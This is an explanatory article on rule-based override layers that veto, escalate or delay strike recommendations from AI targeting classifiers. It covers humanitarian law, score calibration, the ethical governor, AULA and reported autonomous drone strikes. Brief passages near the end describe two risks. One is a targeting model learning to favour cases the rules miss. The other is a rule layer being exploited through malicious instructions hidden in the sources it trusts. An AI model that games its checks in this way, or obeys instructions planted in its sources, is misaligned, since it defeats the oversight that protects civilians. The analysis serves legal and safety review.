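# Rule-based override layers for AI targeting support: veto, escalation and requests for information

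## AI targeting support and the law it must respect

AI targeting support is software that helps armed forces find, identify and rank things they might attack. It takes in images, radar returns, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, and proposes targets to a person, who decides whether to strike. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples, does much of the recognition by labelling objects or people and giving each label a score.

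A classifier can learn to recognize a military truck, but whether a soldier may lawfully destroy that truck at a given moment depends on facts that an image may not contain. Some designs therefore place an override layer above the classifier, a set of explicit, human-written rules that every recommendation must pass. The rules encode international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and the rules of engagement (ROE), a force's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force. The layer can only make the outcome more restrictive, so it can block or delay a proposed strike but cannot add a target or raise a score. Different authors have published parts of this design, and no single publication appears to describe all of it.

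Written rules are appealing because people can read them. A lawyer can review an override layer's rules before anyone deploys it, but nobody can review the millions of numbers inside a trained classifier in the same way. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces NATO's distinction between automated systems, which follow predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and autonomous systems, which pursue goals by a route that may be unpredictable. An override layer is automated in NATO's sense.

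### One recommendation, from sensor to decision

Take an invented case. A surveillance drone films a covered truck on a road outside a village.

The sensor produces a grid of pixels, a heat reading, a position and a time. The classifier turns these measurements into a label with a score, such as "military cargo truck, 0.91". The targeting system combines the label with other information it holds, such as a report of a supply convoy and a list of available weapons, and recommends striking the truck at a given position with a given munition. A recommendation is a proposal to a human decision-maker, not an order to fire.

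Before a targeting recommendation reaches an officer, the override layer tests it against a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "a medical emblem is visible", "the position lies inside the authorised area" or "someone has observed the proposed target within the last ten minutes". The layer uses the answers to produce a verdict and, in a well-built system, a record of the rules that led to it. If the verdict lets the recommendation through, the officer reviews it and decides whether to accept or refuse it.

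The weak point of these rules is the information they rely on. A map and a clock are enough to establish whether the truck is inside the authorised area. Checking for the emblem is harder because it requires a detector, which may well be another classifier using the same blurred image. If the detector misses the red cross on an ambulance's roof, a rule against striking ambulances does little to protect it.

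### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the truck example a person decides on the target, so the system is decision support and not an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target and will probably not know in advance what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will fall.

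This definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, and so do the missile defences on warships. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), that the crew supervises such a system but does not approve each shot. A drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a pilot has already picked.

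The twelve definitions of autonomous weapons that Taddeo and Blanchard collected from states and international organisations differ widely. The British definition covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing machine meets that standard, so a promise not to build such weapons would have constrained very little. The Dutch definition required that nobody could stop the attack after launch. The ICRC's test, based on who picks the specific target, is the most practical for someone building or judging a restraint, because it also determines where a check can be placed.

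The categories are less distinct in practice, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still, by definition, deciding on each target. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists human over-reliance on the output among the risks of decision support.

The same override layer could serve both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, because both at some point turn a label into a proposal to use force, and the legal questions about the target are the same at that point. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed his "ethical governor", a component that checks a machine's proposed lethal action against law and orders, for machines that would fire on their own. In decision support, the layer has the more modest job of keeping plainly unlawful proposals off the officer's screen and slowing down an officer who has begun to trust the system's proposals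 too much.

The layer has fewer options aboard a weapon that has lost its radio link. Nobody can receive a referred case, and further information can come only from the weapon's own sensors. The layer can then do little except block the strike or allow it, and if it allows the strike, the weapon fires.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of IHL supply most of the legal content of the rules.

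Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only while the army is using it that way, and a strike at any other time would probably be unlawful. A person's status can also change, as when a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight and is therefore protected from attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that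 supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm that the attacker should expect to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose a single army truck is parked at night against a full apartment block. The truck is a lawful target, but dropping a bomb large enough to bring down the building would be unlawful, because destroying one truck cannot justify that many deaths. The attacker must make this judgement before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, including indirect effects. If the strike would also cut the power to a hospital, the assessment must include the foreseeable harm there.

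Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be disproportionate. "Feasible" means practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military factors. If the truck will stand next to a market until noon and on an empty road afterwards, and waiting would not sacrifice any military advantage, the commander should wait.

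The ICRC's position gives reason to doubt that rules in software can fully discharge these duties. It holds that people must make the assessments behind distinction, which depend on context and values and resist being fully reduced to a formula. It gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, whose movements may look to a sensor like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. On precautions, it says that an autonomous weapon's technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty, and that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, since the duty to cancel continues during the attack. The ICRC was writing about autonomous weapons and set decision support aside, but rules written months earlier look very much like instructions issued in advance. Some military lawyers, however, read the same treaty article as prescribing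 an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out, so that a machine might one day do it as well as a person.

### Rules of engagement

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds every party to an armed conflict, and no commander can waive it. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that a force writes for itself, usually for one operation, and they mix law with policy and military aims. ROE can add restrictions beyond those in the law, but they cannot permit anything the law forbids.

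Suppose headquarters forbids strikes within two kilometres of a border without its approval. This order has nothing to do with whether a target is lawful. Its purpose may be to keep a neighbouring state out of the war. Headquarters can withdraw the order and reinstate it days later, but it has no such power over the prohibition on attacking a surrendering soldier. An override layer that holds both kinds of rule must therefore record which kind each one is, because an officer with the authority to relax the border rule has no authority to relax the prohibition.

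### What a classifier's score means

The 0.91 beside "military cargo truck" may not be a probability. Many classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for likelier matches but don't correspond to how often those matches are correct.

A calibrated score does match. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(label is correct | score = *s*) = *s*

so that out of 1,000 labels scored 0.9, about 900 are right. If only 700 are right, the classifier is overconfident at that score, and anyone who reads 0.9 as "nine times in ten" will be wrong three times as often as expected. Testers check this by grouping labels with similar scores and counting how many in each group were correct.

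A classifier's calibration is also specific to a setting and can fail when the setting changes. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of the military trucks it meets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. On a test range with 5,000 trucks of each kind, it raises 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so a flag is right about 95 percent of the time. In a region with 200 military trucks and 9,800 civilian ones, the same classifier with the same error rates raises 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so a flag is right about 27 percent of the time. Scores calibrated on the test range would be badly misleading there, and an enemy who disguises vehicles can make them even less reliable.

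Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the chance that a label fits. An object correctly labelled "military cargo truck" may still not be a lawful target, because it may be carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital. Writing about the law in general, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that a single "certain enough" threshold does not reflect how forces actually make targeting decisions. If they are right, a rule that treats any label scoring above 0.9 as certain enough to attack does not represent the law well, however good the score is.

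### The four verdicts

This kind of override layer returns one of four verdicts on each recommendation. A recommendation about the hypothetical truck outside the village could receive any of them.

| Verdict | Effect | Facts that might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks the recommendation | The truck carries a medical emblem |
| Escalate | Sends the case to a named person with the authority to decide it | The truck stands inside the border zone, where only headquarters may approve a strike |
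| Seek information | Withholds the recommendation until someone has checked a stated fact | The last image of the truck is forty minutes old |
| Pass | Lets the recommendation go forward to the ordinary human decision | No rule objects |

Pass is the result most easily misread as a finding that the strike is lawful. It means only that none of the written rules gave a reason to stop. The officer who receives the recommendation must still scrutinize it as closely as if the layer did not exist.

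Seeking information and escalating both delay a strike, but they suit different problems. Another drone pass can show whether a truck is still there, but someone at headquarters has to decide whether they want a strike near the border, because more footage can't answer that.

### Present use and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Armed forces already use AI both for decision support and in autonomous weapons. Israel's military used it in Gaza to generate target lists much faster than human analysts could have alone, and rights groups counted civilians and people with unclear links to militants among the dead, according to Playtech's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. The Israeli military says that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike (Outlook India,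 2026). In Ukraine, both armies fly drones with "last mile" guidance, in which a pilot picks the target and software steers the final approach.

Reports of weapons that pick their own targets are fewer and harder to check. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier.

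The most detailed case is a Russian drone strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026) interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators for the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. They said operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular gas station, where onboard software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall near the station and exploded. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured on the day of the strike; the death toll later rose to three.

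Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drones were autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials say the module from this strike was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and examine code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

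An override layer probably would not have saved these people. The drone never reached its target, so the deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, and rules that test a proposed target do not prevent a collision with a wall. A rule against attacking civilian objects might have blocked the mission earlier, since a gas station is a civilian object unless its use or some other circumstance makes it a military objective. But people chose the gas station, and a force that wants to hit such targets will not write that rule. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks.

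The case for autonomous target selection depends heavily on the contents of the computer module, which outsiders know only from the Ukrainian side's description. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its product, but the photographs came from two other drones, which had not exploded. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the New York Times article. The missing antennas are weak evidence on their own, because a drone on a preprogrammed route would not need them either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system,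 though Rzeczpospolita reports her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed.

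## The original ethical governor and later designs

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of the ethical governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. In their survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) note that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine within safe limits.

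The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If a proposal involves lethal force, the governor either lets it through or replaces it with a null response, so that the robot does not fire. Writing ρ for the proposed action and *P* for the set of permissible lethal actions,

G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in *P*, and G(ρ) = no lethal action otherwise

Most of the engineering goes into working out whether ρ belongs to *P*.

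### From sensor data to logical statements

A module called the evidence generator takes in what the robot perceives, what it proposes to do, the boundaries of the mission and any outside intelligence. It converts these into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility", and posts them on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The module recomputes the statements each time the control software proposes an action.

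This stage discards information about uncertainty. The design assumes that the perception system attaches a certainty λ to every object it classifies, and that someone sets a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If a target's λ falls below τ, the target is not "sufficiently discriminated" and the robot may not attack it. If τ for "combatant" is 0.90, two people classified as combatants with certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 produce the same statement, and no later rule can treat them differently.

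### How the prototype stores and tests its rules

Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a switch showing whether it is active, a short and a full description in English, a category and a logical form. The logical form is the part that the machine evaluates. In the rule on cultural property it reads:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are true, the prohibition applies. The English description prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the logical form blocks attacks on anything near it, so the rule is stricter than its description. The logical form also leaves the meaning of "near" to the evidence generator. A lawyer who reviewed only the list of rules would miss this.

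The prototype keeps the law of war in a long-term database and the rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term one. The design requires two people to authorise any change to the long-term database. But every record has the active switch, which the design lets operators use for overrides. If one operator could turn off a legal prohibition this way, the two-person requirement would achieve little.

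Testing begins only if someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. The governor then checks that the target is sufficiently discriminated and evaluates the active prohibitions, followed by the active obligations. The attack can proceed to the next stage only if

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

is true, where D means "sufficiently discriminated", each F is the condition of a prohibition and each O is the condition of an obligation. A single true F blocks the attack. A single true O is enough to supply the obligation, but it cannot outweigh a prohibition.

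The governor requires an obligation before it permits an attack, because the absence of a prohibition is not a reason to attack. A force could lawfully destroy many enemy objects on a battlefield that it has no orders to destroy. Arkin's team made holding fire the default, so a robot with no obligations never fires. An obligation cannot start an attack by itself, because the governor only tests attacks that the control software has already proposed.

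If the interpreter follows the usual convention of treating unposted statements as false, missing information can either prevent an attack or allow one. When the blackboard lacks the statement that the target is a convoy, the obligation to attack convoys does not apply and the robot holds fire. But when it lacks the statement that a hospital is nearby, the prohibition does not apply and the attack goes ahead.

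If the test fails, the interpreter signals a gate in front of the robot's actuators to suppress the attack and sends the planning software the rule responsible. A separate branch of the algorithm handles a target who has surrendered or is wounded. It changes the target's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

### Choosing a weapon and a release point

An attack that survives the rules goes to a collateral damage estimator, and here the governor stops being a simple veto and begins to plan the attack. It works as follows:

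1. Take the weapon most likely to neutralise the target.
2. Go through the release positions from which it would do so, and discard any that breaks a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position, estimate the "carnage", which combines structural damage with civilian, friendly and enemy casualties, and keep the position with the lowest total.
4. If that total is acceptable given the importance of the target, return the weapon and the position. Otherwise try the next most effective weapon, and block the attack if none is left.

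A table defines "acceptable" collateral damage for each level of military necessity, allowing none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, but a table with this structure allows any amount of collateral damage at level 5. The law forbids excessive civilian harm however important the target is, so an estimator that can never reject a top-priority attack because of collateral damage does not implement proportionality.

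The order of the search causes another problem, because the algorithm stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result and so minimises damage only among that weapon's release positions. In the prototype's invented statistics, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb has a 90 percent chance of neutralising a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20 percent chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. If the bomb's result is acceptable, the algorithm never considers the missile. Four missiles would have about a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴, if the shots are independent). A commander might reasonably reject that option, but the duty to take precautions requires somebody to consider it.

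### The two simulated attacks

The team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulation environment for robots, and described two scenarios in detail. In both, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route through two kill zones. The control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so that the governor has attacks to restrain. The team set military necessity at 2, which allows only low collateral damage.

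In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence generator posts that the target is a group of soldiers, that the drone has discriminated it, and that it is inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The governor suppresses the attack because attacks near cultural landmarks are prohibited. The funeral has no effect on the decision. If the same soldiers had been burying a comrade in an open field, this rule would not have stopped the drone, although civilian mourners might have been standing among them.

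In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the system has an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The estimator searches for a position from which to release the GBU-12. It rejects any position from which the blast would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition, or the apartment building, because the harm would exceed the limit. It finds a position that spares both buildings, and the attack is permitted even though the people in the taxi may die.

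According to the prototype's statistics, the bomb damages structures within 500 feet and can kill or injure civilians within 2,000 feet, so a strike that spares a building can still kill or injure the people inside. Arkin's team reported that expected civilian casualties stayed low at the chosen position, but did not publish the count behind that judgement.

The demonstration shows that the rule engine and the search can produce the intended results when they receive correct facts, but it did not test whether a machine could obtain those facts. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the necessary information up front. Neither scenario involved a misidentified building, a target close to the certainty threshold, conflicting reports or a person trying to surrender. The methods for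 weighing outside intelligence did not yet exist, and the team gave no error rates.

### The 2014 key safety switch

According to Dennis and Fisher, Arkin and a colleague rebuilt the architecture in 2017 to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients can lose facial expression, which can strain the relationship. This governor turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements, and its rules select a spoken intervention or a gesture. It has more time to reason than a weapon does, and a mistaken interruption does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

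Other designers continued to focus on weapons. Arkin's team had described the governor as a deliberate bottleneck. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, argued that a bottleneck would be too slow for a weapon that must observe, decide and act quickly, and that a finite set of constraints could block legitimate attacks. He also objected that the governor does not learn and depends on people to adjust it. The objection about speed matters little in decision support, where an officer's review takes far longer than a few logical tests.

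In Musandu's alternative, the characteristics of the target serve as a key that unlocks the weapon. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a time-stamped "codified key". Its segments record the sensor readings, whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, whether it is a combatant, what fuel and weapons remain, and which other targets and friendly systems are nearby. The key goes to 14 switching rules. One allows a pre-programmed attack, another invites a human operator to carry it out, and another forbids it under the law of war or the rules of engagement. Others stop the weapon when a target surrenders, a ceasefire begins or the key contains errors. Another aborts a missile already in flight, as in Musandu's example of a "man planting a road-side bomb" who turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

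If a key triggers more than one rule, a command module declares a "key clash", cancels any action that the weapon has not yet executed and waits for a new key. This is a cautious way to handle contradictions, but it also cancels actions when the rules agree. For example, a pre-programmed target that opens fire on the weapon could trigger both the rule allowing the planned attack and the rule for attacking aggressors, and the module would cancel both actions.

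The bigger difficulty is that two of the rules start attacks. One responds to hostile action by striking the aggressor "or their supporting structures". The other, which Musandu calls the "Gotcha" rule, initiates an attack when the weapon has learned from observation that a target is hostile. A layer containing such rules can make the outcome less restrictive, so it is not purely a safeguard. The Gotcha rule is also hard to reconcile with Musandu's principle that a weapon may use unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled) to constrain or inspect proposed attacks but never to initiate them. The two are compatible only if the rule relies on another kind of learning, which he does not specify. He deliberately published no source code, and he reported no tests.

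### AULA: orders as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which comes from contract law. AULA's main purpose is to tie the actions of companies' and governments' AI agents to a legally responsible person, and defence is one of its many applications.

AULA expresses an agent's authority in "smart legal instruments", documents that can pair ordinary legal language with a deterministic clause that software can run. Because the clause always gives the same result for the same input, an investigator can later replay a decision and confirm it. The clause need not restate the legal text beside it. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent has a duty to act "as a good agent", but the paired clause only requires it to call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets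 to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

Pairing avoids the impossible task of turning "reasonable" into code. But if a commander paired the duty to take all feasible precautions with a clause requiring a drone image less than ten minutes old, an attack could satisfy the clause and still violate the duty. To catch such cases, AULA provides for an optional second evaluator, which may be a person, a model or both. The evaluator compares the proposed act with the legal text and escalates the act if it doesn't fit the text. Blycha and colleagues accept that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer.

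For a military system, the instruments would contain the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A software component, the legal interlock, checks each proposed act against them and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate or forward. "Forward" sends the case to a central system, for example when a clause depends on information the device lacks. If the device has lost its link, it applies the clauses it already carries, and its authority lapses at the time and place limits set in the mission plan.

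The design also has "conjunction clauses", which require several interlocks to allow an act before it can take place. Each interlock releases its share of a digital credential only after reaching its own allow verdict, and the act needs a specified number of shares. A force could require shares from both a commander's and a legal officer's interlock before a certain class of attack, so that one compromised component could not authorise the attack alone.

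This is weaker than it may sound, because an interlock can reach its verdict by running clauses that the officer approved before the mission. Unless a clause sends the case to the officers, both consents may come from computers evaluating rules, without anyone looking at the target. The check is weaker still when the interlocks share evidence. Suppose each interlock misses a protected building in one case out of ten. Both would miss it in one case out of a hundred if their errors were independent, but in one out of ten if both relied on the same faulty label. Blycha and colleagues make the general point themselves, and recommend spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

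Their worked military example is the fictional Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. Four clauses on a dedicated chip test each manoeuvre, and two more run on the central system once the drone reconnects. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Simulations comparing the harm that agents cause with and without AULA are under way, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet published results.

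### Which verdicts the designs provide

| Design | Veto | Escalate | Seek information | Pass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor (2009) | Yes | No, although it notifies an operator | Suggested in the design, absent from the prototype | Yes, and the robot fires | Built and run in simulation |
| Key safety switch (2014) | Yes | Partly: a rule invites an operator to attack | Partly: a key clash makes the weapon wait for a new key | Yes, and the weapon attacks | Described only |
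| AULA (2026) | Yes, as "deny" | Yes, to a named person | Partly: "forward" consults a central system | Yes, as "allow" | Described; general simulations under way |

Requesting information is the least developed verdict in all three designs. Arkin's team suggested that a robot could manoeuvre to better identify an uncertain target, but did not say how it would choose what to look for. A new key in Musandu's protocol contains whatever the sensors report next, and AULA's central system can supply only what somebody has already recorded. None of the designs identifies a missing fact, such as whether the truck has moved since the last image, and holds the strike until someone has checked it.

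An engineer adapting either of the two weapon designs for decision support would have to send a passing result to an officer's screen instead of to the weapon. The governor's requirement for an obligation would still be useful, because it would remove lawful targets that nobody has ordered the force to attack.

### Putting a learned model below the rules

In the 2009 demonstration, the software below the governor followed a simple instruction to attack identified enemies, and the system received correct facts. In current targeting support, a learned model may supply both the proposal and many of the facts. The main attraction of keeping the rules separate is that they need not change when the source of the proposal does. A prohibition on striking hospitals applies in the same way whether a person, a script or a neural network proposed the strike.

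The statements that the rules test become less reliable when they come from a learned detector, which will sometimes miss a hospital or an emblem. The 2009 design's separate thresholds for each class can partly compensate if the designer requires a high score for labels that help to justify an attack and a low score for labels that protect something. For example, a score of 0.3 for "medical emblem" is weak evidence that the emblem is there, but it is still a good reason not to strike yet.

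Repeated proposals make the problem worse, because the governor recomputes its evidence for each one and Musandu's weapon keeps generating keys. If a detector misses a medical emblem in one image out of ten, and the control software proposes the same strike ten times, the chance that at least one proposal gets past the rule is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, assuming the misses are independent. The real figure would differ because successive images from one camera tend to share the same errors, but a veto that lapses with the next frame gives poor protection. A designer can avoid this by keeping a veto in force until a person or an independent source clears it.

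Independent evidence also helps keep a rule from partly checking the model against itself, as happens when one model both labels the truck and reports that no emblem is visible. A map can give the position of a known hospital, but it can't show a surrender or a funeral. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or had it supplied in a suitable form, and they called the combination of different kinds of evidence particularly under-explored. One of those systems, ETHAN, ranked flight plans for unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles they would violate, but the plans it received already had the violations marked. Formal verification could show that ETHAN followed its policy, but not that the markings were right.

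A learned model may also adapt to the override rules. Blycha and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system pursuing an objective will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme. A targeting model trained to produce recommendations that pass the rules could come to favour cases the rules do not cover, without anyone intending it. After retraining, the model in use may no longer be the one that lawyers and testers examined. AULA would record the state of each model and treat an unauthorised update as grounds for withdrawing the system's authority.

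AULA allows a learned component inside the layer to deny an act, escalate it or demand another approval, but not to turn a denial into permission. If the component fails, the layer loses that added restraint, but the fixed rules still apply. The component may also propose new clauses when a person repeatedly approves the same type of case. Once that person accepts a clause, such cases pass without escalation. In targeting, this could turn a tired officer's habit of approving strikes into a standing rule.

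Some evidence on rule layers above learned models comes from outside the military. Blycha and colleagues describe a test in which Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino placed a deterministic layer between users and four leading language models that gave public-sector advice. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. However, related work by Kereopa-Yorke and others found that a layer that presented every source on its list as authoritative was more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources than a system without the layer, until the researchers added an integrity check. Written advice is very different from targeting, but a targeting layer that accepts every emblem detection or intelligence report as fact would have the same kind of weakness, which an enemy would have good reason to exploit.

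## Turning the law and rules of engagement into Boolean rules

A Boolean rule uses "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) to combine true-or-false statements into a single true-or-false result. The ethical governor's rule on cultural property had this form, and its weakness was the stand-in "near a cultural landmark" rather than the logic. Most of the difficulty in encoding a legal norm is in making choices like this one before writing any logic.

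An override layer can only restrict strikes, so its rules never have to establish that a strike is lawful. A rule is useful if it reliably identifies some of the strikes that should be stopped or delayed.

### Five steps from a norm to a rule

A lawyer and an engineer could encode a norm together as follows:

1. Choose one norm, and record its source and who has the authority to change it.
2. Split the norm into its conditions, including any exceptions.
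3. Write each condition as a predicate that two people looking at the same evidence would answer in the same way.
4. Name the sensor, database or person that supplies the answer, and set a limit on how old the answer may be.
5. Decide what happens when the source has no answer.

No list of norms will be complete, because Article 1 of Additional Protocol I keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers.

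The second step is harder when a rule contains "unless", because the word is ambiguous. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) lists rules of engagement (ROE) for a simulated military checkpoint, the first of which forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. If the evidence does confirm it, the wording leaves unclear whether force is allowed or this rule just no longer forbids it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit if-then-else, so that the programmer must write out every branch. In an override layer, the "else" branch should read "no objection from this rule", because "use force" would turn a restriction into an authorisation.

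Designers can check the fourth step before deployment. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe a model of robot missions that the Naval Postgraduate School in California developed with industry partners. In the model, a vehicle can have a property called "canIdentify", meaning it can recognise an imminent violation of a given constraint. An override layer could use a similar property to reject any rule whose predicates have no source. But the property is either present or absent, so the designer would still need to record error rates, such as that of a camera that misses one medical emblem in ten.

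### Medical units

The law protects medical units in fairly concrete terms. In Additional Protocol I, as listed in the ICRC's treaty database, Article 12 covers their protection, Article 13 covers when that protection ends, and Article 21 covers medical vehicles. Customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol, has related rules on medical personnel (Rule 25) and on people and objects displaying the emblem (Rule 30), as Every Casualty Counts' *Victim status* notes.

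Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, and neither is carrying light weapons for self-defence. A first version of the rule might be:

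Veto if Medical ∧ ¬ProtectionLost

Medical = EmblemVisible ∨ OnMedicalList ∨ ReportedMedical

ProtectionLost = HarmfulAct ∧ WarningGiven ∧ WarningIgnored

The last two steps of the procedure then give each predicate a source and a fallback.

| Predicate | Source | If the source has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| EmblemVisible | Image detector with a low threshold | Hold the case until a usable image arrives |
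| OnMedicalList | Database of hospitals, clinics and known ambulances | Hold the case until the database responds |
| ReportedMedical | Intelligence and liaison reports | Continue, and note that nobody has reported on the vehicle |
| HarmfulAct | Commander, on legal advice | Assume there was none |
| WarningGiven, WarningIgnored | The officer who issued the warning | Assume that neither has happened |

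The rule needs all three ways of qualifying as "Medical" because legal protection doesn't depend on displaying the emblem. An ambulance is still protected if its crew has removed its markings for fear of attack. If it is also absent from the list and from all reports, the rule will miss it, and improving the logic can't fix that.

The rule is still usable because its main conditions concern a mark, an entry on a list or an event that somebody can record, so sources other than the classifier can confirm them. Nobody has to weigh one value against another. When the rule wrongly blocks an attack, the usual result is delay. An enemy who painted a red cross on an ammunition truck would protect it only until a person with authority established the deception and lifted the veto.

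The table assigns "HarmfulAct" to a commander because it is the only predicate that requires real legal judgement. If a classifier could set it, a false report of gunfire from a hospital window would help remove the hospital's protection.

### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 of the Protocol and customary Rule 47 protect people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or unable to defend themselves. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape:

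HorsDeCombat = (InEnemyPower ∨ Surrendering ∨ Incapacitated) ∧ ¬HostileAct ∧ ¬Escaping

This rule is no harder to write as logic than the medical rule, but it is harder to apply. No database lists who is currently surrendering, and people who surrender don't carry a standard emblem. The layer therefore depends on a detector to recognise behaviour that may last only a few seconds. A soldier lying still beside a damaged truck may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim.

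Choosing a default is also hard when the layer cannot tell whether someone is surrendering. If it treated everyone who might be surrendering as surrendering, it would block every attack on people. If it treated the absence of a detection as proof that nobody was surrendering, it would protect only people whose gestures resembled the detector's training images. For the two exceptions, hostile acts and escape attempts, the rule should assume that none occurred unless someone has observed one. Otherwise, a blurred image could lead the layer to disregard a surrender.

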